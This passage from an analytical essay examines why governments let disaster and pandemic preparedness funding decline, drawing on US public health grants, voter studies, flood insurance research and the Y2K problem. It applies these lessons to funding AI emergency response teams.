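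Ohio also had a computer system for reporting infections that was older than the iPhone. State officials had wanted to replace it for years but lacked the money and political backing. During the pandemic, nearly 96% of the local health departments that the state auditor surveyed reported problems with it. Staff had to click through several pages of questions for each patient, even on days when Columbus had 500 cases, and could enter some answers only in an unsearchable comment box. Emergency money can pay for a new system, but a department can hardly install one and retrain everybody in the middle of an outbreak.

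Health officials in Seattle once rehearsed mass vaccination. Patty Hayes, the public health director for Seattle and King County, recalled that the arrangements collapsed when funding ran out after the fear that followed 11 September had faded. Her department later had to vaccinate the whole county against COVID-19, with Microsoft hosting one site and Starbucks helping to design others.

Roberts and Hayes both want larger budgets, and nobody has measured how many lives another ten planners in Columbus would have saved. COVID-19 also overwhelmed well-funded health departments. But the Columbus team did lose half its staff, which shows how cuts reduce staffing when most of a grant pays for salaries. Small AI teams face a similar risk, because a team of 20 that loses half its members may no longer be able to cover nights and weekends.

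Capacity can shrink even when a budget stays level. The CDC's funding was about $9.1 billion in fiscal 2026, almost unchanged from the year before. But by May 2026 the agency had about 3,600 fewer employees than at the end of fiscal 2024, a loss of roughly 28%, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

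### The decision for 2027

President Trump has asked Congress to cut the state and local grant by more than half in fiscal 2027 and to end the hospital grant. The House Appropriations Committee approved a very different bill on a party-line vote in June. The amounts come from *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026), an analysis by NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials.

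| Grant | Fiscal 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and cities | $735 million | $350 million | $750 million |
| Hospitals | $307 million | $0 | $70 million |

Congress had not chosen between them by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee finished releasing its own draft bills on 16 November, and the stopgap law funds the government at 2026 levels, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

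Congress may not approve the president's request, which repeats many of the health cuts that he proposed for fiscal 2026 and that Congress largely rejected (NACCHO, 2026). The state and local grant seems to have enough support in both parties to survive, though an extra $15 million is a rise of only 2% and probably won't keep up with inflation. The hospital grant has less support. The House committee would end that grant's main payments to states, citing a lack of funds, while adding $100 million to the three programmes for drugs, vaccines and stockpiles.

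These proposals don't fit well with the idea that governments cut readiness when things are quiet. In 2025 the country had 2,285 confirmed measles cases, the most in a year since 1991, and the 2024–25 influenza season was the first in seven years that officials classed as highly severe. The administration announced its withdrawal of pandemic funds during this period. COVID-19 had faded from view, but disease in general had not. As with the cuts to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, both lost interest and political conflict seem to have mattered.

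### Ebola in 2026

Since May 2026, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested how much readiness the world kept after earlier epidemics. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which has no licensed vaccine or treatment. By mid-September there had been more than 7,800 confirmed cases and nearly 3,800 deaths. Only one recorded Ebola outbreak has been larger, and none has grown faster, according to Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo is the UN Pandemic Meeting's Real Test* (2026).

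Two leading vaccine candidates, one from Oxford and the Serum Institute of India and the other from Moderna, entered their first human trials in the summer, within a few months of the start of the outbreak. Having laboratories, manufacturers and an international funder of epidemic vaccines already in place helped a lot. A vaccine that had already passed its first safety trial could have been used in Congo much sooner, but somebody would have had to pay for that trial in a year when the virus was causing little trouble.

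The outbreak is evidence that money spent after one emergency may leave people unready for a closely related one. It is weaker evidence that budget cuts caused the deaths. The American grants pay for American health departments, so their decline had no direct effect on a Congolese province. It is also unclear whether anyone cut a Bundibugyo vaccine programme that would otherwise have succeeded. Funders had many viruses to choose from and could reasonably have given this one low priority.

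Governments showed little panic during the outbreak, and their behaviour fits the neglect phase of the panic-neglect cycle. Heads of state were due to meet at the United Nations on 25 September to discuss pandemic preparedness, while the epidemic was still growing. Their diplomats had already negotiated the declaration, so the leaders had nothing left to debate. The previous such meeting, in 2023, produced few commitments other than to meet again. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but in September they were still negotiating what a country receives in return for sharing virus samples. Congo had shared its samples without waiting for those terms. Moderna has promised at least 500,000 doses to poorer countries if regulators license its vaccine, but it was unclear how many Congo would get, or when.

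### How much of the fall was neglect?

A budget can fall for reasons other than neglect. The first grants may have included one-time costs, Congress may have been cutting spending generally at the time, or the original sum may have been too high.

One-off costs explain some of the fall. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in England, the United States and West Germany, describes a brief surge in American laboratory spending after 2001. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and computer networks, which they did not have to buy again the next year. But they also hired staff and began to offer service around the clock, and those costs recur every year.

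The shape of the decline suggests that equipment accounts for the smaller part of it. If Congress had only stopped paying for start-up costs, the grant should have dropped within a few years and then kept pace with prices. Instead, according to the review by Murthy and colleagues, funding per person fell steadily from 2003. The grant was still losing value after inflation two decades later. Columbus lost its staff after 2006, when the start-up period should have been over. Equipment also wears out, as it did in Ohio, so it is not only a start-up cost.

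General austerity is a stronger explanation. Public health's share of US health spending fell from 3.18% in 2002 to 2.65% in 2014, Healio reported, a decline of about a sixth. State public health spending per person fell by 16% between 2010 and 2019, and state and local departments lost at least 38,000 jobs between the 2008 recession and 2019. Preparedness jobs were among those lost.

Congress did, however, increase funding for some health programmes in the same period. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that CDC funding for prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, spent more on prevention between 2008 and 2019. Together with the steady funding for stockpiles, this makes it hard to attribute the whole decline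 to a shortage of money. When budgets were tight, legislators tended to favour research and supplies over state and local readiness.

Advocates too readily dismiss the idea that Congress was correcting an overgenerous start. Measured readiness improved as the grant shrank. According to ISHN's *Since 9/11*, the number of jurisdictions able to carry out emergency countermeasures doubled, and by 2016 every jurisdiction reported having the full infrastructure to manage an incident. Perhaps the states had built what they needed and could maintain it for less. But the evidence comes from articles in a journal supplement that the CDC's own preparedness office paid for. Also, a department that has an incident management system may still not have enough people to run it for two years.

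Ten years later, the government still lacks the information to show whether $735 million is too little or $940 million was too much. It has defined 15 capabilities that public health departments should have in an emergency and four for the health care system, such as large-scale testing for a new disease. But GAO found that the federal health department neither collects nor analyses information on whether the states can meet them.

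In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement*, the advocacy group Trust for America's Health asks Congress for $1 billion for the grant in fiscal 2027. That is about 40% less than the first grant was worth in 2024 dollars, so even the programme's supporters are not trying to restore its original size. The present grant is roughly a quarter below their request. Lobbyists ask for what they think they can get, so they may believe the need is greater. But a shortfall of a quarter is a more defensible estimate of neglect than the full 55% fall.

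Starting the series at a peak also exaggerates the decline, since fiscal 2002 was the first budget after a national shock. In 2000, the federal government had scattered programmes for particular threats, and the CDC had only just begun to fund training centres for preparedness. The anthrax letters produced a lasting gain over that baseline. The programme they inspired has continued through four presidents' terms and still pays for health departments to prepare in years without a major emergency.

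After the terrorist attacks of the mid-1990s, including the release of nerve gas in Tokyo, the US federal government set up the Metropolitan Medical Response program in 1996, which brought police, fire, ambulance and hospital staff together to plan in 127 localities. The program has had no federal funding since 2011, according to *Healthcare Preparedness*. The funding may have ended because fear of attacks had faded, but there was also hard bargaining over the federal deficit that year, and newer grants already covered some of the same work.

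Evidence from two or three American programmes isn't enough to separate these causes. Since 2002 the country has had at least five health emergencies, a deep recession and several changes of government, often too close together to tell which of them changed the budget. Congress also approves most of this money one year at a time, so it has many chances to cut it. A country that sets health budgets for several years at a time, or funds its health departments mainly from local taxes, might lose readiness more slowly, or lose it all at once.

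## Why do governments cut back: voters, officials or forgetting?

Political scientists have used election results and surveys to study why governments let readiness decline. Most of this research is about floods and storms, which happen often enough to compare. The best-known explanation is that voters reward politicians who help after a disaster and ignore those who prepared for it. Other researchers blame officials for misreading voters, or people's tendency to forget past dangers.

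Voters probably get too much of the blame for cutbacks. Most Americans say they want money spent on preparedness, even at some cost to themselves, but they seldom learn who spent it. Officials who get no credit have little reason to spend much at any time, which explains why budgets are low better than why they fall. Forgetting and routine yearly budgeting better explain a decline, though the evidence for both is less direct.

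### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. For each of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they added up what each county had received in the previous three years. Relief spending was mostly payments to people, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending paid for flood control, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

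Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county's vote changed as its own funding changed, because counties that get a lot of relief may always have voted differently from counties that get little. They accounted for disaster damage in the county and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as the economy.

Disaster relief won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The study concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure" for disasters.

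Federal spending over the same period mostly followed those incentives. The table gives Healy and Malhotra's totals per person for the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness for natural disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The drop of two-thirds between 2000 and 2004 reflects a shift in officials' priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, rather than neglect. The government was giving fire departments large new grants, mostly to prepare for terrorism. With those grants included, preparedness spending rose to $3.55 a person.

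Healy and Malhotra also tested several possible reasons for this behavior. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over all three years, which is evidence against the idea that voters remember only recent events. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, so the reason doesn't seem to be that presidents get no credit for projects their successors finish. Larger projects, which people should notice more easily, did no better than small ones.

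The best-supported explanation was that voters reward money they receive themselves. Payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them, such as a grant to strengthen their roofs.

The evidence that relief wins votes is weaker than an experiment would provide. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and a White House that sends them more money may also try to win their votes in other ways. Relief can also fail to win votes. The government delivered more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but news coverage focused on the mishandled rescue, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections.

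### How much preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending averts about $15 of damage, and other researchers often repeat that figure. They first compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles (eight years). Damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower where that spending was 1% higher.

The rest is arithmetic. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion per four-year cycle, so a 0.105% reduction is worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% more costs $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by the cost gives

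$49.4 million / $6.7 million = $7.37

for each dollar, in a single cycle. A levee keeps working after that, though it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, each further cycle's saving shrinks by a factor of about 1.48:

$7.37/1.48 + $7.37/1.48² + $7.37/1.48³ + … ≈ $15.

This figure is rough, since the statistical margin of error on the first step alone would allow anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and governments tend to do the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would probably save less. Still, even a return of $3 per dollar is good.

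However, the $15 is a poor guide to the value of an AI response team. Healy and Malhotra separately examined spending meant to improve disaster response, such as firefighter training and emergency planning. They found no clear sign that it reduced damage, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. They also counted only damage to property and crops, not the lives that responders save. An AI team on call is much more like a trained fire crew than a levee, so its supporters need separate evidence of its value.

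### Could voters be right to withhold credit?

Voters could behave in the way Healy and Malhotra attribute to myopia without being short-sighted. In the mathematical model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), fully rational voters would punish a politician for spending more on preparedness, even though they know they are getting too little of it.

In the model, voters don't know how likely a disaster is or whether a politician is honest. A corrupt politician likes to build flood defences whether or not anybody needs them, because some of the money can be diverted, while an honest one builds only when the danger is real. Voters who see the spending therefore can't tell which kind of politician they have.

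Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and always build, while the 80 honest ones build only when needed, which is a quarter of the time. Then 20 corrupt and 20 honest politicians build. Half of the builders are corrupt, compared with a fifth of all politicians, so a sensible voter has less trust in a politician who builds. Politicians who want to be re-elected learn to hold back, even where the danger is real. Voters understand this and re-elect them anyway, because an incumbent who holds back has given no new reason for distrust. Relief raises less suspicion because everyone can see that the flood happened.

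This proves that the pattern in the election results doesn't require foolish voters, though not that real voters think this way. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, tested a closely related idea in southern Malawi, where rivers flood almost every year. He asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. He randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness or relief, and whether the work had succeeded.

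People gave candidates more credit for trying to provide relief than for trying to prepare, but they valued the two about equally when they had worked. Each person made six choices, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more willing to reward candidates for trying it. Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption explained the results. In Malawi, at least, doubt about whether preparing will do any good seems to matter more.

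### What people say they want

Election results are only indirect evidence of what voters want. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median allocation to preparedness was 48%. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the combined spending.

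Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that 48% is below half, and look for reasons the public does not allocate more. The gap between 48% and 3% seems more important for budgets. But a person with no opinion might also split the money roughly in half, so the answer is weak evidence of a firm preference.

Their experiment tested whether people would change their minds on learning how much preparedness saves. They told one randomly chosen group that more investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People given no such information allocated $44.4 million to preparedness on average, and the informed group allocated $5.25 million more. That is a rise of 12%, which is modest after such a dramatic claim. Telling another group about the kinds of relief available made no difference.

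Bechtel and Mannino also asked people about a dam that would cost $2 million and reduce future flood damage by about $20 million. More than 30% opposed it or were undecided. They had read that some people thought the dam wasn't worth building because the river flooded only once every ten years. People could make the same objection to an AI response team, which would wait longer between emergencies.

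In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the main challenge to the idea that voters are reluctant to fund preparedness. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 about natural and public health disasters. They called preparedness spending "prevention" and warned people that more of it might mean higher taxes. When asked which should come first, 69% chose preparedness and 20% chose relief.

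Gilens and colleagues then tested whether people's support for preparedness was sincere. Before mentioning preparedness, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up preparedness, nearly as many as the 33% who brought up relief. People who later read ten arguments for putting relief first still favoured preparedness by almost as wide a margin as people who hadn't. They rated the danger that officials would misspend the money as only a middling reason to prefer relief, which counts against the corruption part of Gailmard and Patty's model.

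Support also crossed party lines. Strong majorities of Trump voters, Republicans, people who distrust government and people who distrust experts put preparedness ahead of relief, and nearly half of each group wanted to spend more on preparedness.

The most direct answer to Healy and Malhotra came from asking people about an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In different versions, the governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for preparedness or relief, or refused to do so to avoid those costs. Raising preparedness spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for preparedness and 1.5 for relief.

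People can support spending in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and 82% of the 11 passed, compared with 75% of all such proposals over a similar period. The approved measures included $800 million for flood projects in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

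With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the comparison shows ordinary support at best. Legislatures also tend to propose measures they expect voters to approve, and some of the votes followed a disaster. Gilens and colleagues found a statewide poll for only one measure, a Californian flood-protection bond in 2006, the year after Katrina. About 60% of those with an opinion told pollsters they would vote for it, and 64% of voters did. These votes are good evidence that people will pay for specific works when asked. They are weaker evidence of support for staff and training, which rarely appear on a ballot.

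### Wanting preparedness without rewarding it

Voters can want preparedness and still fail to reward it if they never hear about it. In the survey, Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done. In a real election, voters see relief on television and may get a cheque, but most never hear that the county has trained a new emergency team.

If few voters know about preparedness spending, election results could almost completely hide their support for it. Suppose the spending persuades 9.9% of the voters who know about it to back the governor, but only one voter in fifty knows. The governor's vote share then rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra could not have reliably detected so small a gain, and an official reading the results would conclude that voters don't care about preparedness.

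Many officials do seem to believe that voters care more about disaster relief than preparedness. Legislators typically assume this, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. Their 2022 paper, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. It found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and that both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. Yet the legislators reported paying less attention to voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

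This mistake can sustain itself. Legislators who expect no votes from preparedness don't publicise it, so voters don't hear of it, and the election result seems to confirm what the legislators expected. Consistent with this, local politicians in a Canadian survey cited by Gilens and colleagues gave more support to long-term investments if they believed that voters could look beyond the short term.

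There is some evidence that publicity and local involvement could help preparedness win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each under Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, but they warn that other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

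Lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. In Malawi, Hartmann's participants knew what both candidates had done and still gave more credit for trying to provide relief, perhaps because they had more experience of relief or less faith that their government could carry out a plan. People who receive relief are also easy to identify and have a strong reason to speak up. Legislators hear from few of the people a plan protects, even if most would approve of it, because those people don't know that it protects them.

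Short, who co-wrote the American survey, says that officials who expect voters to punish them for this spending are wrong. But he attaches conditions in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026): a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties back the project, and officials explain what losses and suffering it would prevent. Those conditions are hard to meet when the budget pays for people who will usually be waiting for a crisis.

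### Do people forget?

If voters never rewarded preparedness, budgets should always be low. Budgets that rise and then fall need a cause that also changes over time, and memory is the obvious one. Household insurance is the best evidence, because people decide each year whether to keep buying it.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied flood insurance across most of the United States. The federal government sets the premiums, which hardly change after a flood, so a rise in sales mostly reflects a change in what people expect. In communities that flooded, policies per person rose by 8% that year. The increase peaked at 9% the year after and then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect it. When a community flooded again, sales rose and fell in the same way.

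Most of these places had decades of flood records, so one more flood should have told residents very little. Gallagher used a standard model of learning to show how little. A person starts with a rough belief about the chance of a flood, then updates it by counting floods and years:

expected yearly chance = (*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*)

Here *S* is the number of floods so far, *t* is the number of years, and *α* and *β* set the starting belief. As *t* grows, each new flood changes the belief less.

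In the version with forgetting, each year's evidence keeps only a fraction *δ* of its weight from one year to the next. If *δ* is 0.8, last year's flood counts as 0.8 of a flood, one from two years ago as 0.64, and one from ten years ago as about 0.1. Years without floods lose weight at the same rate, so however long the records go back, they add up to only about five years' worth of evidence.

Two hypothetical towns each have 50 years of records and five floods. Only one floods the next year, and then both stay dry. Residents of the flooded town estimate a higher yearly chance of a flood than residents of the other town, and the table shows the difference. It leaves out the starting belief and uses 0.8 for illustration.

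| | Just after the flood | Nine years later |
|---|---|---|
| Residents remember everything | 2.0 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
| Residents forget (*δ* = 0.8) | 20 percentage points | 2.7 percentage points |

If people remember every past flood, a new one hardly changes their minds, but the small change lasts. Forgetting produces a large jump and then a fast decline, which is much closer to what Gallagher saw. His simulations always fit best when older floods got less weight.

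Individuals may not be forgetting, however. Some residents move away, and the newcomers never saw the flood. In Gallagher's model, ordinary migration could produce the whole pattern without anyone forgetting. Flood insurance sales also fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which supports this explanation. But counties where more people moved in each year showed no clear difference. People may also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call availability bias.

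A 9% rise means nine more policies for every hundred already held, so most people without insurance still didn't buy it. Buying insurance is also very different from supporting public spending. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster in the past ten years were no more supportive of public preparedness spending than anyone else. Recorded damage in their home counties didn't predict support either. A flood may persuade people that another one is likely without changing what they want the government to do about it.

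Public concern seems to fade too. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% of voters ranked flood protection first. The two questions differed, so the real fall was smaller than it looks. Gilens and colleagues found that support for more preparedness spending fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 receded, while support for more relief fell by 3.0. They correctly stress that people still put preparedness first, but the larger drop in support for it is what one would expect if people were forgetting.

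Most disasters don't seem to start a panic-neglect cycle. In the counties that Healy and Malhotra studied, preparedness spending didn't rise significantly after disaster damage. They suggest that only very prominent disasters, such as Katrina, change public opinion and policy. Forgetting can therefore explain cutbacks after a few famous disasters at most.

### Causes inside government

Readiness could decline even if the public remembered everything. Under yearly budgets, a single defeat in Congress can leave a programme smaller for years. Suppose a programme has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing a tenth of its budget, and never gets the money back. After twenty years it will have lost 18% of its budget on average, even with no cuts in most years. Such losses would produce a slow decline like that of the American public health grant without any change in public opinion.

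None of the voter studies directly tests whether governments cut back because urgency fades, but the New Orleans levee project is an example of an effort losing momentum. The federal government began strengthening the levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005. Healy and Malhotra interpret the delays as a sign of fading urgency, although a project that needs new money every year for decades can also fall behind for more routine reasons.

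Short terms of office give officials another reason to put off preparedness. In the calculation behind the $15 estimate, only about a third of the benefit arrives in the first four-year cycle. An official who pays for a levee bears the whole political burden and leaves most of the benefit to successors. Healy and Malhotra's results count against one version of this argument, since projects that finished within a single term won no votes either. But they tested how voters behave, and an official may still prefer to spend on something that shows results before the next election, whether or not voters would have rewarded spending on preparedness.

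A change of leadership can also end a programme that works. The new Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People there later credited the programme with limiting the damage, and FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that they thought it had been a success.

Staff turnover could make an agency forget a crisis, much as migration makes a town forget. If 15% of employees leave each year, fewer than half of those who worked through a crisis will still be there five years later. Their successors can read the reports, but they won't know which parts of the plan failed or whom to call. CISA's loss of contacts with industry is one example, though ordinary turnover didn't cause it. No study here measures how much readiness agencies lose through turnover.

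Agencies can also learn the wrong lesson from a crisis. FEMA officials said their agency turned towards relief partly because critics of its response to a 1989 earthquake in California and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failures to help victims. An agency that responds to such criticism will get better at relief but may prepare less.

### Which causes would apply to AI?

The causes inside government already apply to AI. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, depends on yearly appropriations and has had trouble keeping a director. Unlike with a levee, most of the benefit of an AI response team falls within an official's own term, because the team protects people from the day it starts work and its knowledge of current models goes out of date within a few years. But the official will probably never see the team used. If the chance of an emergency is 5% each year, the chance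 of one during a four-year term is about 19%.

People would also lack information about AI readiness, perhaps more so, because they can see a levee but an AI team's exercises may involve company secrets or classified material. Officials who want credit for such a team would have to publish what they can, such as how often it practises and how quickly it responds. Nobody in these surveys answered a question about AI. The 69% who put preparedness first were thinking of hurricanes and epidemics, so support for AI readiness could be higher or much lower.

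Gailmard and Patty's model may fit AI better than it fits floods. Voters can look up how often a river has flooded, but nobody can tell them how likely an AI emergency is. Some of the money would go to AI companies or their former employees, which would give voters a reason for the kind of suspicion described in the model. Voters could have these doubts without having lived through a disaster. Independent audits and a record of successful exercises might reduce their doubts, just as seeing preparedness succeed reduced doubts in Malawi.

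Politicians can win votes through relief only after a disaster, and only if the government sends money to people who can vote. An AI-assisted attack on a water system could lead to such payments. But if the main victims were companies, or if the damage were hard to trace to AI, relief might win few votes, and politicians would have less reason to favour it over preparedness.

No AI emergency has yet harmed large numbers of voters, so fading public memory can't explain why AI readiness is limited today. If one does occur, it might also affect voters who weren't harmed. Gallagher found that after a flood, insurance sales also rose in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with one that had. The rise was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted for several years. People reacted just as strongly when the flooded place was far away or had a different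 flood history from their own, so news of one AI emergency might increase support for preparing for AI emergencies of every kind.

A sharp rise in spending after the first AI emergency could be a reasonable response to new evidence rather than panic. One more flood barely changes a risk estimate based on fifty years of records, but AI emergencies have almost no record. Suppose someone starts by putting the yearly chance of an AI emergency at 5% and gives that guess as much weight as twenty years of evidence. After five quiet years, the estimate falls to 4%. An emergency in the sixth year raises it to 7.7%, nearly double, without any forgetting or overreaction. If that person remembered everything, another nine quiet years would lower the estimate only to 5.7%. A budget that returned to its old level within a few years of an emergency would therefore be much better evidence of forgetting than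 the initial rise.

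## Does successful preparation make itself look needless?

Successful preparation leaves little damage to remember, so even a public that never forgot a disaster could misjudge whether it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars to fix and which many people now remember as a false alarm.

The paradox describes a real error of reasoning, but it can also be used to excuse unnecessary spending, because an exaggerated threat would end just as harmlessly. Some of the spending on the year 2000 bug was probably unnecessary. An AI response team will also have the more basic problem that most years will bring no emergency to contain, so it will need another way to show that it is effective.

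General Omar Bradley spoke of a "preparedness paradox" to a US congressional subcommittee in 1949. He meant that the country could bankrupt itself by spending too much on its army, yet had to spend heavily to have one ready. The present meaning, that successful preparation makes itself look needless, became common during the COVID-19 pandemic. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, described the problem this creates for budgets at a health summit in October 2026. She said the success of pandemic prevention "is measured by the crisis that never happened" (Hossain, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*, 2026).

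### How much a harmless outcome should change a belief

Suppose an observer gives even odds that a threat is serious. If it isn't, harm will be small whatever anyone does. If it is, preparation will keep the harm small in 80% of cases. The threat then arrives and does little harm. The chance that it was serious is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

The observer should be slightly less worried than before. A second observer ignores the preparation, and thinks that a serious threat would have done little harm only 10% of the time. For that person, the chance falls to

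(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

Both people saw the same event. The gap widens if the threat returns and preparation works again. The table assumes that the threat is either serious every time or never serious.

| Harmless outcomes in a row | Belief that the threat is serious, allowing for preparation | Belief, ignoring preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 9% |
| 2 | 39% | 1% |
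| 3 | 34% | 0.1% |

A team that succeeds three times could therefore persuade a careless observer that it has nothing to do.

Officials can make the opposite mistake and credit preparation for every harmless outcome. The careful observer's belief that the threat was serious also fell, so a harmless outcome is never evidence of a serious threat. Out of 100 serious threats and 100 mild ones, 180 would end harmlessly with preparation. Preparation would keep 80 of the serious threats small, but 10 of those would have done little harm anyway, so only 70 of the 180 would have ended badly without it. An official who claimed credit for all 180 would be wrong about 110 of them.

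The argument depends on how much difference preparation makes, which here is the difference between 80% and 10%. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the preparation. People still disagree about this in the case of the year 2000 computer bug.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. From about 1995, companies and governments checked their software line by line and repaired or replaced it. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion, the figure in The Conversation, to $500 billion.

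Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Then, as TIME puts it, "relief gave way to derision". In one survey that year, 63% of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers thought the Y2K problem had been mostly hype. The historian Zachary Loeb told WEKU (2024) that if a society does what a crisis requires, people will often remember the crisis "as being a joke".

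The people who did the work disagreed. According to Newsday, John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's council on the year 2000 problem, testified that everyone he knew who had worked on it believed they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure. They knew the systems best, though they also had the most reason to think their work had mattered. But the fault was certainly real. A consultant who led repairs in the 1990s wrote in the Gulf Times that engineers found it in computers that controlled factories. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had year 2000 glitches.

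The serious dispute is over how much of the repair was worth doing in advance. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to keep working and fixed the rest only if they failed. His best evidence comes from countries and businesses that did little. Italy's official year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries mostly ignored the problem, but neither suffered serious failures. Nor did America's 23 million small businesses, many of which had not prepared.

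Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner, a consultancy that had helped raise the alarm, expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as accounting systems moved into the 2000 financial year. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That goes a little too far, because the absence of critical failures in the first third of the expected total is good evidence against hundreds of them later, but not against a handful, and a single one in a payment system could have been very expensive.

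The Senate committee judged the American effort justified but was surprised by how well other countries did. It suggested that outsiders had overestimated how much some of them relied on computers, and that multinational companies had repaired systems in the countries where they operated. Late starters had also worked faster by using tools and lessons from the countries that went first. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries were more used to coping when things go wrong.

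Quiggin replies that low reliance on computers cannot explain Italy's case, and that if late starters could borrow other countries' work, Australia should have waited too. The first reply is strong, but the second is weaker because some country had to do the work before others could borrow it.

Quiggin probably has the better case on ordinary office software, where a failure would have been a nuisance that somebody could fix within days. His case is much weaker on power, payments and air traffic, and he exempts critical systems himself. Nobody can say how much money was wasted, because governments didn't try to find out. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its 17-page official report afterwards did not compare costs with benefits.

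A fair judgement also depends on the date of each decision. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested that 0.001% would fail, at least 2,000 times fewer. Ordering a wide search for faulty chips may have been a good decision in 1998, but a manager who was still paying for one in December 1999 probably hadn't looked at the new evidence.

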